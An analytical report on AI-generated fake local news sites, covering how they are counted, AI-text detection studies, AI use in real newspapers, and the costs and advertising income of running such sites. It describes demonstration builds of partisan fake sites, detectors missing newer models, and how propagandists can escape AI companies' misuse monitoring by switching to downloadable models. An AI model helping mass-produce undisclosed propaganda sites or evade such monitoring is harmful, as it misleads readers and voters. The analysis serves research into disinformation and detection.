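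The dataset gives another reason to doubt Metric Media's claim of more than five million articles a month. The 967 Metric Media sites in the dataset published about seven million articles in 34 months, or about 205,000 a month, even counting each site's copy of a story separately.

Copying from real newsrooms was already common. Horne and Gruppi compared articles published within a few days of each other, giving more weight to rare words, and counted a pair as copied if its similarity score exceeded 0.85 out of 1. Between May 2021 and August 2022 they found 36,063 articles that pink slime sites had copied from real local outlets and 12,447 from the Associated Press. If a language model reworded each sentence, many such pairs would score below 0.85, so the same test today would probably miss much of the copying that Leibowitz and Etling noticed by reading.

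### NewsGuard's list of partisan sites

NewsGuard keeps two lists that people often confuse. Its partisan list covers sites that pose as local news for a political group or a hostile government, whether or not they use AI. Its AI list covers AI content farms, which are news-like sites of any kind that publish largely machine-written text without clearly disclosing it. Prism might not have qualified for either list, since it had no known political backer and it disclosed its use of AI, though not very prominently.

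The most detailed breakdown of the partisan list dates from November 2022, when the list had 1,202 entries. NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) names five groups, but its figures for them add up to 1,179, 23 fewer than the total.

| Group | Political side | Sites, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric Media | Right | 1,079 |
| The American Independent | Left | 56 |
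| Local Government Information Services | Right | 35 |
| Courier Newsroom | Left | 8 |
| The Main Street Sentinel | Left | 1 |
| Not broken down | | 23 |

Metric Media made up nine-tenths of the list, so the total depends heavily on which sites are counted as part of that network. Horne and Gruppi assigned it 967 sites with working feeds, while Columbia Journalism Review puts the number at more than 1,200, probably because the Tow Center's researchers include its sister brands.

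The number of partisan sites has barely changed since before ChatGPT. Golding's *Your State's Been Pink-Slimed* counted more than 1,200 in September 2020, a month after Bengani reached the same figure. NewsGuard's total was 1,197 in April 2024, according to Pima County Public Library in Arizona. NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) put it at 1,265 that June, and a later version of the tracker, quoted in beSpacific's *Fake Local News Sites Tracker*, listed 1,268. By the 2026 midterms, AFP's figure was nearly 1,200.

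| Date | Sites counted | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | More than 1,200 | Bengani |
| September 2020 | More than 1,200 | Golding |
| November 2022 | 1,202 | NewsGuard |
| April 2024 | 1,197 | NewsGuard |
| June 2024 | 1,265 | NewsGuard |
| After June 2024 | 1,268 | NewsGuard |
| Autumn 2026 | Nearly 1,200 | NewsGuard |

The count jumped in June 2024 because NewsGuard had identified 167 sites apparently run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, and 64 of them posed as local outlets. Without those 64, the list had 1,201 entries, one fewer than in November 2022. The count later fell to nearly 1,200, perhaps because NewsGuard stopped counting the Russian sites as pink slime, but this is a guess.

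The total can stay stable while the sites in it change. Brewster and Sadeghi (2024), in *Pink Slime Time*, reported new partisan launches seven months before the 2024 election. In its 2024 announcement, NewsGuard also named States Newsroom, a nonprofit covering state governments that was not among the five groups of 2022. If the list added new sites and a whole new network but grew only by the Russian sites, others must have closed or been dropped from it.

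In TechNewsWorld's *‘Pink Slime’ Sites Outnumber Daily Newspapers on the Web*, the media critic Dan Kennedy argued that NewsGuard was stretching the term by including States Newsroom. He has a point, because States Newsroom employs reporters who cover statehouses under their own names, while automated sites use scripts to post items such as fuel prices under the names of towns they have never covered. NewsGuard says it objects to these networks because they tell readers little or nothing about their political agenda. That is a reasonable test of transparency, but it puts working newsrooms and automated sites into the same total.

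Which states the sites target most is also uncertain. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reported that 45% of the 1,265 sites targeted swing states, and listed Illinois first among the most frequently targeted states. California is not on Axios' list, but it had the most outlets in NELA-PS, with 78, followed by Texas with 62. Axios may have ranked the states by something other than the number of sites.

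NewsGuard presented the June 2024 figure as a tipping point because it exceeded the 1,213 daily newspapers left in the country. It concluded that the odds were "better than 50-50" that a website claiming to cover local news was fake. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it leaves out weekly papers, broadcasters and online newsrooms, which are most of the real local outlets in many places. An audit of AI use in American newspapers, described below, drew on 1,528 papers in a single summer, so newspapers with working websites alone outnumber the sites on the partisan list. Without Dougan's 64 sites, the list would not have passed the number of dailies. A reader's chance of seeing a fake site also depends on how many people visit each site, which the list doesn't measure.

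*Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024), an article on NewsGuard's own website, later paired the 50-50 claim about fake local news with a count from a different list, 1,121 AI-generated sites, although most of those sites may not have claimed to be local.

The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*, a 2026 opinion piece, gives a higher figure of more than 1,600 pink slime sites but cites no source. No known NewsGuard count supports this figure, and the total AFP reported later that year contradicts it. It may come from adding 1,265 to the 358 AI content farms that NewsGuard has linked to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, which gives 1,623. If so, it combines two lists with different definitions, includes sites aimed at Europe and probably counts some of Dougan's sites twice.

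### NewsGuard's list of AI content farms

The AI list has grown fast. It began in May 2023 with 49 sites in seven languages, some so careless that the chatbot identified itself in the articles, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. MediaPost reported that the total more than doubled in two weeks, and The Decoder later covered a count of nearly 1,000. The list reached O'Connor's figure of 1,121 on November 11, 2024. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced a total of 3,006, which seems to be the latest public figure, and said it was finding 300 to 500 new sites a month. If that rate has held and few sites have been removed, the list would now have between about 5,600 and 7,400 entries.

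NewsGuard has changed how it finds the sites, though. The early evidence was often a chatbot's error message or stock phrase that an operator had pasted into an article without reading it. Anyone can search for such phrases, and they are good evidence that a machine wrote the text and no editor checked it. But operators who delete the error messages, or use a model that rarely produces them, stay off the list.

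By March 2026 NewsGuard was using detection software from Pangram Labs, which sells tools for identifying machine-written text. The software flags sites where a substantial portion of the content appears to be AI-generated, and NewsGuard's analysts review the results to remove false positives. This method can find sites whose articles contain no obvious slips.

The list's faster growth may partly reflect NewsGuard's new detection system. The list gained about 60 sites a month from May 2023 to November 2024, and an average of about 118 a month from then until March 2026. NewsGuard reported 300 to 500 a month for the new system, and at that rate the whole second increase would have taken only four to six months. Some of the acceleration is presumably real, because the tools became better and cheaper. But a new detector also finds sites that already existed, and NewsGuard has not published how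 many of the 3,006 its older method would have caught. The doubling in two weeks in 2023 also looks like the discovery of a backlog of existing sites.

The criteria have changed along with the method. The March 2026 announcement gives three: substantial AI content, no clear disclosure, and a presentation that would lead an average reader to assume human authors. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues list a fourth in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's public tracker page: strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. They updated that page five days after the announcement, with the same total of 3,006. Software that analyzes text probably can't establish a lack of oversight, so either the analysts check this separately for each site or the tracker page describes the older method.

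Only a minority of these sites are known to imitate local papers. NewsGuard's typical examples have generic names such as Times Business News. The only local-looking group that NewsGuard counts separately is the 358 sites of Storm-1516, about 12% of the total. The rest may include more fake local sites, but NewsGuard does not say how many.

A count from France suggests that the AI list also misses many sites. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the news site Next, has been collecting AI-generated news sites, mainly in French, since early 2024. He had more than 4,000 in July 2025, according to *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025). A year later, *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a release from the publishers' association GESTE, the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie and Next, put the number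 at nearly 15,000. One reporter's list, mostly in one language, was about five times as long as NewsGuard's list in 16 languages. Manach doesn't use NewsGuard's definition, and a different threshold for what counts as a news site could explain part of the gap. But he probably also searched more thoroughly, since it would be odd if France had several times as many such sites as the rest of the world combined.

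Manach's work also casts doubt on using the number of sites to measure scale. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites he found, which would average dozens each. An operator who registers another fifty addresses and fills them with the same material raises the count by fifty, even if nobody visits them. The French audience study covers only 232 of the sites, ones that its panel visited and that had ranked highly in Google Discover or been recommended by Microsoft's MSN portal.

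NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these numbers. It licenses the AI list to brands and advertising agencies and supplies it to automated ad-buying platforms, so that clients can avoid the sites. It also licenses its reliability ratings to AI companies. One executive said that NewsGuard adds sites to its database so that advertisers "won't be suckered into funding them". Selling the data gives NewsGuard a reason to announce large totals but also to avoid false accusations, and its commercial interest doesn't make the count wrong. But NewsGuard doesn't publish the full list, and people have to request it, so outsiders can't easily check a sample.

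Conservatives have attacked the company's judgment more broadly. In the Washington Free Beacon article *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, Sibarium (2026) objected that AI companies use NewsGuard's ratings even though it rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. NewsGuard says its criteria are apolitical and transparent, and its low ratings for Courier Newsroom and the American Independent, both on the left, partly support this. Sibarium's complaint is about scores on a 100-point scale. It matters more for the partisan list, where someone has to decide which political outlets are posing as neutral, than for the AI list, where the main questions are who wrote the text and whether the site admits it.

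### Samples of the wider web

A list of sites can grow just because its compilers search harder. Two groups at American universities avoided this problem by using random samples to estimate how much of the web is machine-written. They drew the samples from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved copies of web pages since 2008. Neither study is about local news, but both give a sense of how much of the growth in NewsGuard's list could reflect an increase in machine-written text across the web.

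*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a program for identifying sites where a language model wrote most of the prose. Judging single pages is unreliable, so the program takes 15 pages from each site, strips out menus and repeated text, and discards any page with too little English prose. It then runs Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable and gets a lower score. The program summarizes the distribution of the page scores as nine numbers, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and a simple classifier uses them to decide whether the site is mostly machine-written.

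The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 10,000 sites archived in 2014, before modern language models, and on 1,172 sites whose articles they had replaced with machine-written ones. It wrongly marked about 0.12% of the human-written sites (the false positive rate) and missed about 1.5% of the machine-written ones. A low false positive rate is essential when most sites are human-written. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sites are machine-written. If a detector finds all 500 but also wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,500, it adds 95 errors, and about one in six of the sites it marks is human-written. At 0.12%, it adds only about 11 errors, or one in 45 of the sites it marks.

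He and Govindan applied the program to 117,069 sites archived between 2020 and July 2026, and it classified 7.3% of them as mostly machine-written. The study's better-known figures come from grouping the sites by the date of their earliest archived page in the sample, which is only a rough guide to when each site began.

| Earliest archived page | Share of sites mostly machine-written |
|---|---|
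| July to December 2022 | 2.0% |
| January to June 2025 | 25.0% |
| January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

So the 20.9% refers to new sites, and the share among all existing sites is much lower. The 2.0% could include sites that started in 2022 with human writers and switched to AI in 2024, so it doesn't quite measure the web as it was in 2022.

The dip after early 2025 is probably misleading. In September 2026 He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with Wix, a commercial website builder that had just updated its AI, and their program recognized none of them. It also missed sites they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models. Pangram's commercial detector caught every page in a smaller test, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. The result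 for 2026 also rests on only 2,839 sites.

Most of the machine-written sites have nothing to do with news, and many belong to plumbers, clinics and software firms that filled their pages with generated text. But a few clusters closely resemble the networks that reporters have found. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and carried over 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes. All the articles on each site were credited to one fictitious author. The sites averaged roughly 16,000 posts each, more than twice what an average Metric Media site published during the whole NELA-PS collection. Another 32 sites ran on identical code and linked to a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings.

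He and Govindan also examined sites in Bing's results for how-to searches. Two-thirds of the machine-written sites had an archived page from before 2023. About a third of those older addresses had been unused, nearly empty or missing from the archive for years before the AI text appeared. This is the same tactic as reviving a newspaper title, applied to sites that were not newspapers.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the other study, measures pages instead of sites and defines AI content much more broadly. It sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimates that about 24% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The similarity to He and Govindan's 20.9% for new sites is a coincidence, because the 24% includes pages on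 which someone used AI to tidy a paragraph, and He and Govindan tried to exclude that kind of polishing.

Visokay and colleagues corrected for the mistakes that detectors make, and the basic idea is simple. If a share *p* of pages contains AI text, a detector flags the AI pages it catches plus the human pages it gets wrong:

flagged share = *p* × (share of AI pages caught) + (1 − *p*) × (false positive rate)

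As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 3% of human ones, and flags 20% of a sample. Solving for *p* gives (0.20 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 22%. The real error rates vary with the language, the length of the text and the type of site, and nobody knows them exactly. The study's statistical model estimates them together with *p*, using labelled test texts and the fact that pages archived before 2022 should contain almost no AI text. The final range for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, accounts for the remaining uncertainty. That narrow range depends on the test texts fairly representing how well the detectors handle the newest models.

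They also found that the rise has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. This is another reason to doubt the dip that He and Govindan reported. However, Visokay and colleagues cite work by the marketing company Graphite that found a roughly stable share of AI text among newly published English articles from early 2025 to early 2026. A stable share of new articles could still raise the overall share as newer pages make up more of the archive, but would not easily explain why the rise sped up.

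Little-linked sites, those to which few well-connected sites link, accounted for 78.8% of the increase. A new fake newspaper would usually start out in this group, but the group contains 99% of domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and an Elks Lodge in Florida. It also holds 70.5% of pages, so the growth was only modestly concentrated there. By August 2026, AI text had reached 27.5% of pages in the least-linked tier and 11.6% in the most-linked, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union.

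Because so many websites have started using language models, NewsGuard's AI list would probably have grown even if operators of fake news sites had been no more likely to use them than other website operators.

### Real newspapers use the same tools

AI text is also a poor sign that a newspaper is fake. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram's detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector marked 9.1% as containing AI text (5.2% wholly generated and 3.9% mixed).

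Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which profits if people trust its detector, so the company's claim of one false positive in 100,000 news texts is worth checking. An outside study cited by Russell and colleagues found a rate of 0.08%, eighty times higher. Even at that rate, the detector would have wrongly marked only about 150 articles in the whole collection, out of some 17,000 it marked. On a test set of 1,000 articles, GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labelled human and 78.4% of those it had labelled AI. The labels on individual articles are therefore less reliable than the overall figure.

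Papers with a print circulation below 100,000 used AI in 9.3% of articles, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. Use also varied by owner, exceeding 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, two chains of local papers, but staying under 1% at Hearst, once a Journatic client. Weather stories had the highest average AI score of any topic, and they were also an obvious subject for template automation.

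Russell and colleagues read 200 of the marked articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 outlets, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI use with conditions, and two had banned it. In a separate fact-check, 41% of the articles labelled as AI-generated contained invented claims. So a genuine newspaper may publish unreliable AI-written text without disclosing it.

NewsGuard's newer definition would also cover a struggling local paper that generates much of its copy with AI and doesn't disclose it, since that paper would meet all three of the March 2026 criteria. The older requirement, that nobody exercises significant oversight, would separate the paper from a content farm, but it is the hardest of the four to verify from outside. NewsGuard's analysts may well recognize a real newspaper, but automated detection alone would not, because it doesn't show whether a site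 has a newsroom in the town it is named after.

### The count that nobody has published

No source has repeatedly counted fake local news sites using one definition. NewsGuard's partisan list comes closest, and it shows no clear growth since 2020 apart from the Russian sites. However, it leaves out commercial operators such as Prism, the South Florida Standard and whoever revived the Ashland Daily Tidings. The AI list and Manach's French list include commercial operators but don't separate local titles from the rest. The count of 358 sites linked to Storm-1516 is limited to AI sites that imitate local papers, but it covers only one operation on a single date.

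A proper count would need a sample of sites that claim to cover a named place, drawn the same way at two or more dates. The first sample could date from 2019, using Common Crawl's older snapshots. Someone would then have to check whether each site has a real newsroom and a named owner, regardless of what software wrote the articles. This checking would take the most work. It took two news organizations and an expert who could read the site's code to conclude that the South Florida Standard had no reporters.

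## What the sites cost to run and how they earn money

Setting up a site like the South Florida Standard costs about $100 if the operator hires a freelancer, who gets most of the money.

An operator may have to pay for five things: text, editing, a web address with hosting, promotion, and concealment. The web address and hosting cost a few dollars a month. Promotion can cost almost nothing or, for partisan networks that advertise on Facebook, millions of dollars. Concealment includes inventing staff, using local phone numbers and keeping employees quiet. In 2012 Journatic offered its workers $50 for reporting any journalist who contacted them, provided they had not replied, and it had stopped putting its name in job advertisements (Poynter, 2012). The $50 was more than twelve times what it paid for a typical story.

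Paying writers for text costs hundreds or thousands of times as much as generating it with a language model. Language models also make it cheaper to invent staff.

### The price of an article

Journatic paid its writers $4 for a story that took about 20 minutes and $2 for one that took about ten. Both rates come to $12 an hour, the company's own estimate of its writers' average earnings. Its workers in the Philippines got 35 to 40 cents a story, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Are low paid Filipino researchers the answer to US newspaper woes* (2012). Journatic said those workers only gathered information, so 40 cents may not have been the full price of an article.

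No template network has published what its articles cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Metric Media's sites carried roughly 20,000 near-identical reports on fuel prices in 78 days. If someone paid $12 an hour spent eight hours writing and testing the template behind them, the labor cost about half a cent an article.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024), whose author works at NewsGuard. It puts the cost of generating 50 to 100 articles a day at $3 a month or less, or 0.1 to 0.2 cents an article. He and Govindan paid more, up to 1.7 cents a page, based on a $300 budget for generating the text of 1,172 test sites with about 15 pages each. They used eight models, including older and more expensive ones such as GPT-4, and each page came with its web formatting.

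AI prices have fallen sharply since 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has dropped about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026) give the example of a difficult multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

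The 13-fold figure probably overstates the recent fall in price for news articles. It is an average over five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves writing (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). The price of any given ability also falls fastest when the ability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the price fell by 66% a quarter at first, but two years later it was falling by 32% a quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year. Models could already rewrite a news story in 2023, so the slower rate seems the better guide. Applying it to the Journal's estimate gives a few thousandths of a cent by late 2026. An operator who prefers a newer model for its better prose would pay more.

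Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research finding that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.23 a year on another.

| Way of producing text | Cost per article | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Journatic writer, 20-minute story | $4 | Piece rate, 2012 |
| Journatic worker in the Philippines | 35–40 cents | Piece rate, 2012; may exclude writing |
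| Template | About 0.5 cents | Illustrative: a day's work over 20,000 articles |
| Language model, 2024 | 0.1–0.2 cents | The Wall Street Journal's estimate |
| Language model, 2026 | Probably under 0.1 cents | Extrapolated from Roodman and Bye |

A language model is thousands of times cheaper than a Journatic writer, but it saves an operator almost nothing on stories a template can produce. The calculations below use one cent an article, which is high for 2026 and allows for failed attempts.

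### Sites built as demonstrations

Several people have built fake news sites to see how hard it was. The earliest, *NotRealNews.net*, used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its builder trained the model further on hundreds of thousands of news articles, then ran it through eight Google accounts on Colab, a service that lends computing power, and published the results from four Raspberry Pis, which are cheap hobby computers. The builder reports 3.1 million views from New York City, San Francisco and Columbus, but nobody else seems to have checked that number. If the builder's account is even roughly right, a hobbyist could fill fake city news sites with machine-written text at very little cost before ChatGPT existed.

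About two months after ChatGPT's release, Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy program at the Poynter Institute, used it to create material for an invented newspaper, the Suncoast Sentinel of St. Petersburg, Florida (Poynter, 2023). ChatGPT produced a masthead in under half an hour, and another free tool made headshots for the staff in about two minutes. ChatGPT also wrote a corrections policy, letters to the editor, code for the homepage, and an article accusing local officials of rigging an election. Mahadevan doesn't say what this cost, but it was probably very little.

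The articles were poor. ChatGPT twice named a mayor who had left office several elections earlier, and it could not supply the size or cost of a redevelopment project, which any local reader would have wanted to know. A profile of a fictitious business app credited it to two brothers called Tom and Jerry. The headshots, bylines and layout were more convincing than the articles. Mike Caulfield, a media literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told Mahadevan that these features used to be expensive enough to keep some impostors out. Language models may save the most on this part of concealment. Journatic also invented bylines, but it did not give each one a photo and a biography.

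Later that year an anonymous security professional using the name Nea Paw built CounterCloud, which fed articles to ChatGPT and published replies arguing the opposite. It cost less than $400 a month to run, according to IT World Canada's *Researcher build AI propaganda machine to highlight the evils of disinformation*. Paw spent nearly two months building it, and that much skilled labor would have cost far more than the monthly running cost.

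By 2024 freelance developers were selling automated news sites online. A writer for the Journal found dozens of them on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, charging between $30 and $350. He hired Huzafa Nawaz, a young developer in Pakistan, for $80 and spent another $25 on the web address and hosting. Two days later the site, the Buckeye State Press, was publishing rewritten Ohio news without crediting the outlets that had reported it. Hosting would cost about $5 a month from then on.

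Nawaz had at first ignored the request for a partisan slant, so the author added it himself by editing the instructions to ChatGPT. The site then praised Bernie Moreno, the Republican Senate candidate, wherever it could. It credited him, without evidence, with supporting high school basketball and worked his name into the obituary of a woman from Youngstown. Two days later, a small change to the same instructions made the site support his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown. A human staff could also have switched sides on request.

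Nawaz said he had built more than 500 such sites. At $80 each, 500 sites would have earned him $40,000, and he would have been paid whether or not his customers ever sold an advertisement. The count is his own, but even half of it would equal about a quarter of the number of sites on NewsGuard's AI list at the end of that year.

The other build with itemized costs came to $365.63. In June 2024, a journalist at 404 Media, a technology news site, hired a Fiverr freelancer in Turkey to build an imitation of the publication. The imitation published 53 articles in a day, including an uncredited copy of a story the journalist had published that day.

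All these costs are for creating a site, not for attracting readers. The Journal's author kept the Buckeye State Press behind a password, so it had no audience. The costs also exclude editing the articles, which affects the total more than the price of the model does.

### Musser's cost model

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out when a language model saves money for a propagandist who still has a person check everything. Micah Musser, of Georgetown University, was modeling short social media posts, but the same reasoning works for articles. His model has five main variables:

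- *w*, a writer's hourly wage, from $1.41 to $9.53
- *L*, the number of posts a writer produces in an hour, from 5 to 25
- *IC*, the cost of having the model generate one post, from $0.0006 to $0.024
- *α*, how many times faster a person can generate and review a post than write one, from 2 to 10
- *p*, the share of the model's posts that are usable, if necessary after a light edit

A human-written post costs *w*/*L*. With a language model, the operator has to go through 1/*p* posts to find one that is usable, and each costs *w*/(*αL*) in labor plus *IC* for the model. So the model saves money when

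(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) ÷ *p* < *w*/*L*

Let *α* be how many times as fast a person can review posts as write them, and *p* the share of the model's posts that are usable. Because labor costs much more than the model does, the model saves money roughly when *α* is greater than 1/*p*. If a person can review posts six times as fast as they can write them, the model saves money as long as more than about one in six of its posts is usable.

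Musser didn't know the true values, so he drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges above. On average, a model became worthwhile once 25% of its posts were usable, with 95% of the results between 12% and 51%. If 75% were usable, the cost per post would fall by about two-thirds, saving about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, though this estimate is very uncertain and ranges from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

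The wage and output figures came from job advertisements and press reports about two related organizations, one of them the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg company that ran fake social media accounts for Russia. The range for *α* came mostly from studies of programmers using AI to complete code, and it is hard to say how well those results apply to propaganda. Musser also warned that a model good enough to write posts might fail at writing articles.

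Journatic's figures give a version for local news. Take *w* as $12 and *L* as three stories an hour, so a human-written story costs $4. Suppose that *α* is 6, that 75% of the model's stories are usable, and that each costs one cent to generate. Then a usable story costs

($12 ÷ 18 + $0.01) ÷ 0.75 ≈ $0.90

That is a saving of more than three-quarters. Of the remaining 90 cents, 89 pays for the reviewer's time and one pays for the model, so a story published without review would cost one cent.

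This is why the model's outdated token price matters little. Musser used GPT-4's price at the time, equivalent to $60 per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies bill). Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions later fell by a factor of 40 per year. But Musser's own tests showed that his results barely depended on this price (*IC*), so the 25% threshold would hardly move.

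Musser was less accurate about review, expecting that few operators would publish without it except in campaigns meant only to distract people, where quality doesn't matter. By 2026 Prism was publishing local news without anyone editing individual articles. Models had become more reliable, but the errors in Gallup suggest that Prism also accepted a lower standard. A careless operator can therefore save nearly the whole cost of the text, more than Musser's estimate of up to 70%.

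Musser also asked whether AI companies could make misuse expensive by monitoring for it and closing accounts. He assumed that each closure would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative were human writers, a company would have to catch about 4% of the posts to drive propagandists away from its model. If they could switch to a slightly worse downloadable model, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. Training their own model for $4.6 million would make sense only above roughly 410 million posts. Downloadable models have improved a great deal since 2023, so monitoring probably adds even less to a propagandist's costs now, and it would be a minor problem for someone running a dozen fake newspapers.

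### Advertising, and the views an article needs

Most commercial operators rely on programmatic advertising, which is sold automatically, usually without the brand choosing the site. In May and June 2023, NewsGuard's analysts examined 55 AI-generated sites that carried such advertising and found 393 advertisements from 141 large companies, including banks, luxury stores and carmakers. Google had served 356 of the advertisements. *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) reports that all 393 appeared beside articles containing chatbot error messages. One article about food had 15 Google advertising slots.

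That shows big brands were paying for ad space on pages no editor had read, but not how much the sites earned. NewsGuard picked the 55 sites because they carried advertising, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many AI-generated sites make money.

The views an article needs to cover its cost depend on what it cost and what the advertising pays:

views needed = 1,000 × cost per article ÷ advertising income per 1,000 views

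The table's $5 rate is only an illustration. The 50-cent rate comes from HackerNoon's *Lessons learned from sharing 30 fake stories created with ChatGPT*, which describes an experiment that reached just over 10,000 people and made $5. This is weak evidence, since it is one person's account and the money may not have come from advertising, but it suggests that the rate can be very low.

| Cost per article | Views needed at $5 per 1,000 | Views needed at 50 cents per 1,000 |
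|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| $4 (Journatic writer) | 800 | 8,000 |
| 40 cents (Journatic worker in the Philippines) | 80 | 800 |
| 1 cent (language model) | 2 | 20 |

Two thousand readers is a lot for a story about a small town's school board, but two is easy to reach. When the text costs one cent, almost any article that a search engine shows to anyone will cover that cost, so operators no longer have much reason to leave out a town or a subject.

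The site also has to cover its fixed costs. At $5 per 1,000 views, the Buckeye State Press would have needed 21,000 views to recover the $105 and about 1,600 a month after that. At 50 to 100 articles a day, 1,600 views a month is about one view per article or fewer.

Drew Chapin's 17 sites, including the South Florida Standard, had about 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors by his account, The Florida Trib reported. He was after search rank, but if he had sold advertising at $5 per 1,000 views and each visitor had looked at one page, he would have earned $220. Text from a language model at one cent a page would have cost $35, and 17 web addresses at $10 each would have cost $170, leaving $15 for hosting. At Journatic's $4 a page, the text alone would have cost $14,000. Language models would therefore have turned a large loss into a roughly break-even business, with web addresses as the largest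 expense.

An operator can try to make up for tiny margins by running more sites. Nebojša Vujinović Vujo, a former DJ in Serbia, told Wired that he ran over 2,000 websites with ChatGPT's help, according to WORLD's *Chatbot news network*. If each address cost $10 a year and he earned $5 per 1,000 views, he would need four million views a year to pay for the addresses alone. That is 2,000 views per site, which seems achievable, particularly if some of the addresses once belonged to real publications and still had readers.

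AI-generated sites also seem to have access to worse advertising. He and Govindan checked which advertising systems the AI-generated sites they studied used and compared them with those on other sites.

| Source of income | Mostly machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Google AdSense, open to most sites | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Four more selective or better-paying advertising firms | 3.7% | 6.3% |
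| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |

The machine-written sites were also less likely to use newsletter software (2.3% compared with 7.1%). He and Govindan conclude that these sites make their money from people who visit once. Good Daily, the network that found a buyer, was unusual in building a list of subscribers and asking them for donations.

### Blocking lists

Advertisers can refuse to appear on particular sites by listing addresses for their buying software to avoid. In 2023 these lists were often out of date, as Brewster and colleagues noted, and AI-generated sites multiplied faster than anyone updated the lists. Google's rules already barred advertisements from pages of "spammy automatically-generated content". After reporters pointed out some of the sites, Google removed advertising from many of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated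 text are pulling in money*.

NewsGuard now updates its list continuously, and buying platforms such as The Trade Desk can apply it before they bid for ad space, but advertisements still appear beside false stories. In October 2025 a site called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The page carried advertisements for AT&T, Expedia and YouTube, which Google owns.

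Blocking could still work better than trying to make text expensive again, because it can stop operators from recovering their fixed costs. If a site that cost $105 is blocked after 10,000 views, it has earned $50 at the illustrative rate and its owner loses $55. An operator who does the work himself and pays only $10 for an address breaks even at 2,000 views, so the block has to come before then to make him lose money. Checking a site with Pangram's detector costs a little over $1, based on He and Govindan's estimate, which is about a tenth of the price of a new address.

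The hard part is finding each new site before it earns back what it cost. Small local sites are probably the hardest to find in time, since they have few visitors and people outside the town have little reason to look at them.

### Income that does not depend on readers

Blocking lists can't reduce the income of an operator who doesn't sell advertising. The 32 sites that He and Govindan connected to a Russian link-selling network carried no advertisements and no affiliate links (links that earn a commission on sales). A page on such a site can earn money without human visitors, so the formula for views doesn't apply to it.

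The South Florida Standard's administrators said they planned to sell the site once it ranked well. They called such sales common in their trade but gave no price. Chapin's reputation business depends on the client's fee. That fee would presumably have to cover several days of a consultant's time, so the cost of a dozen articles would be a small part of it, whoever writes them.

Political clients pay for influence, and the sums are larger. Metric Media's companies, for example, received $14 million over two years. Governments also hire private firms for influence operations. Musser cites research that found at least $60 million in public contracts for such work between January 2019 and November 2020. These clients don't need an article to earn back its cost, though they may care a great deal whether voters see it.

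### Who gained most from cheap text

How much an operator saves depends on how much of the budget went on text in the first place. If text is a share *s* of the total cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, the new total is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of the old one. With text 100 times cheaper:

| Text as a share of cost before (*s*) | New total, as a share of the old | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.901 | About 10% |
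| 0.5 | 0.505 | About 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.109 | About 89% |

The saving can never exceed *s*, however cheap text becomes. If text became 1,000 times cheaper instead of 100, the operator in the bottom row would save 90% instead of 89%. Most of the saving came when models first became good enough to replace a paid writer. Text is now only about 8% of that operator's much smaller budget, so the 13-fold annual fall in AI prices will hardly reduce the site's costs further.

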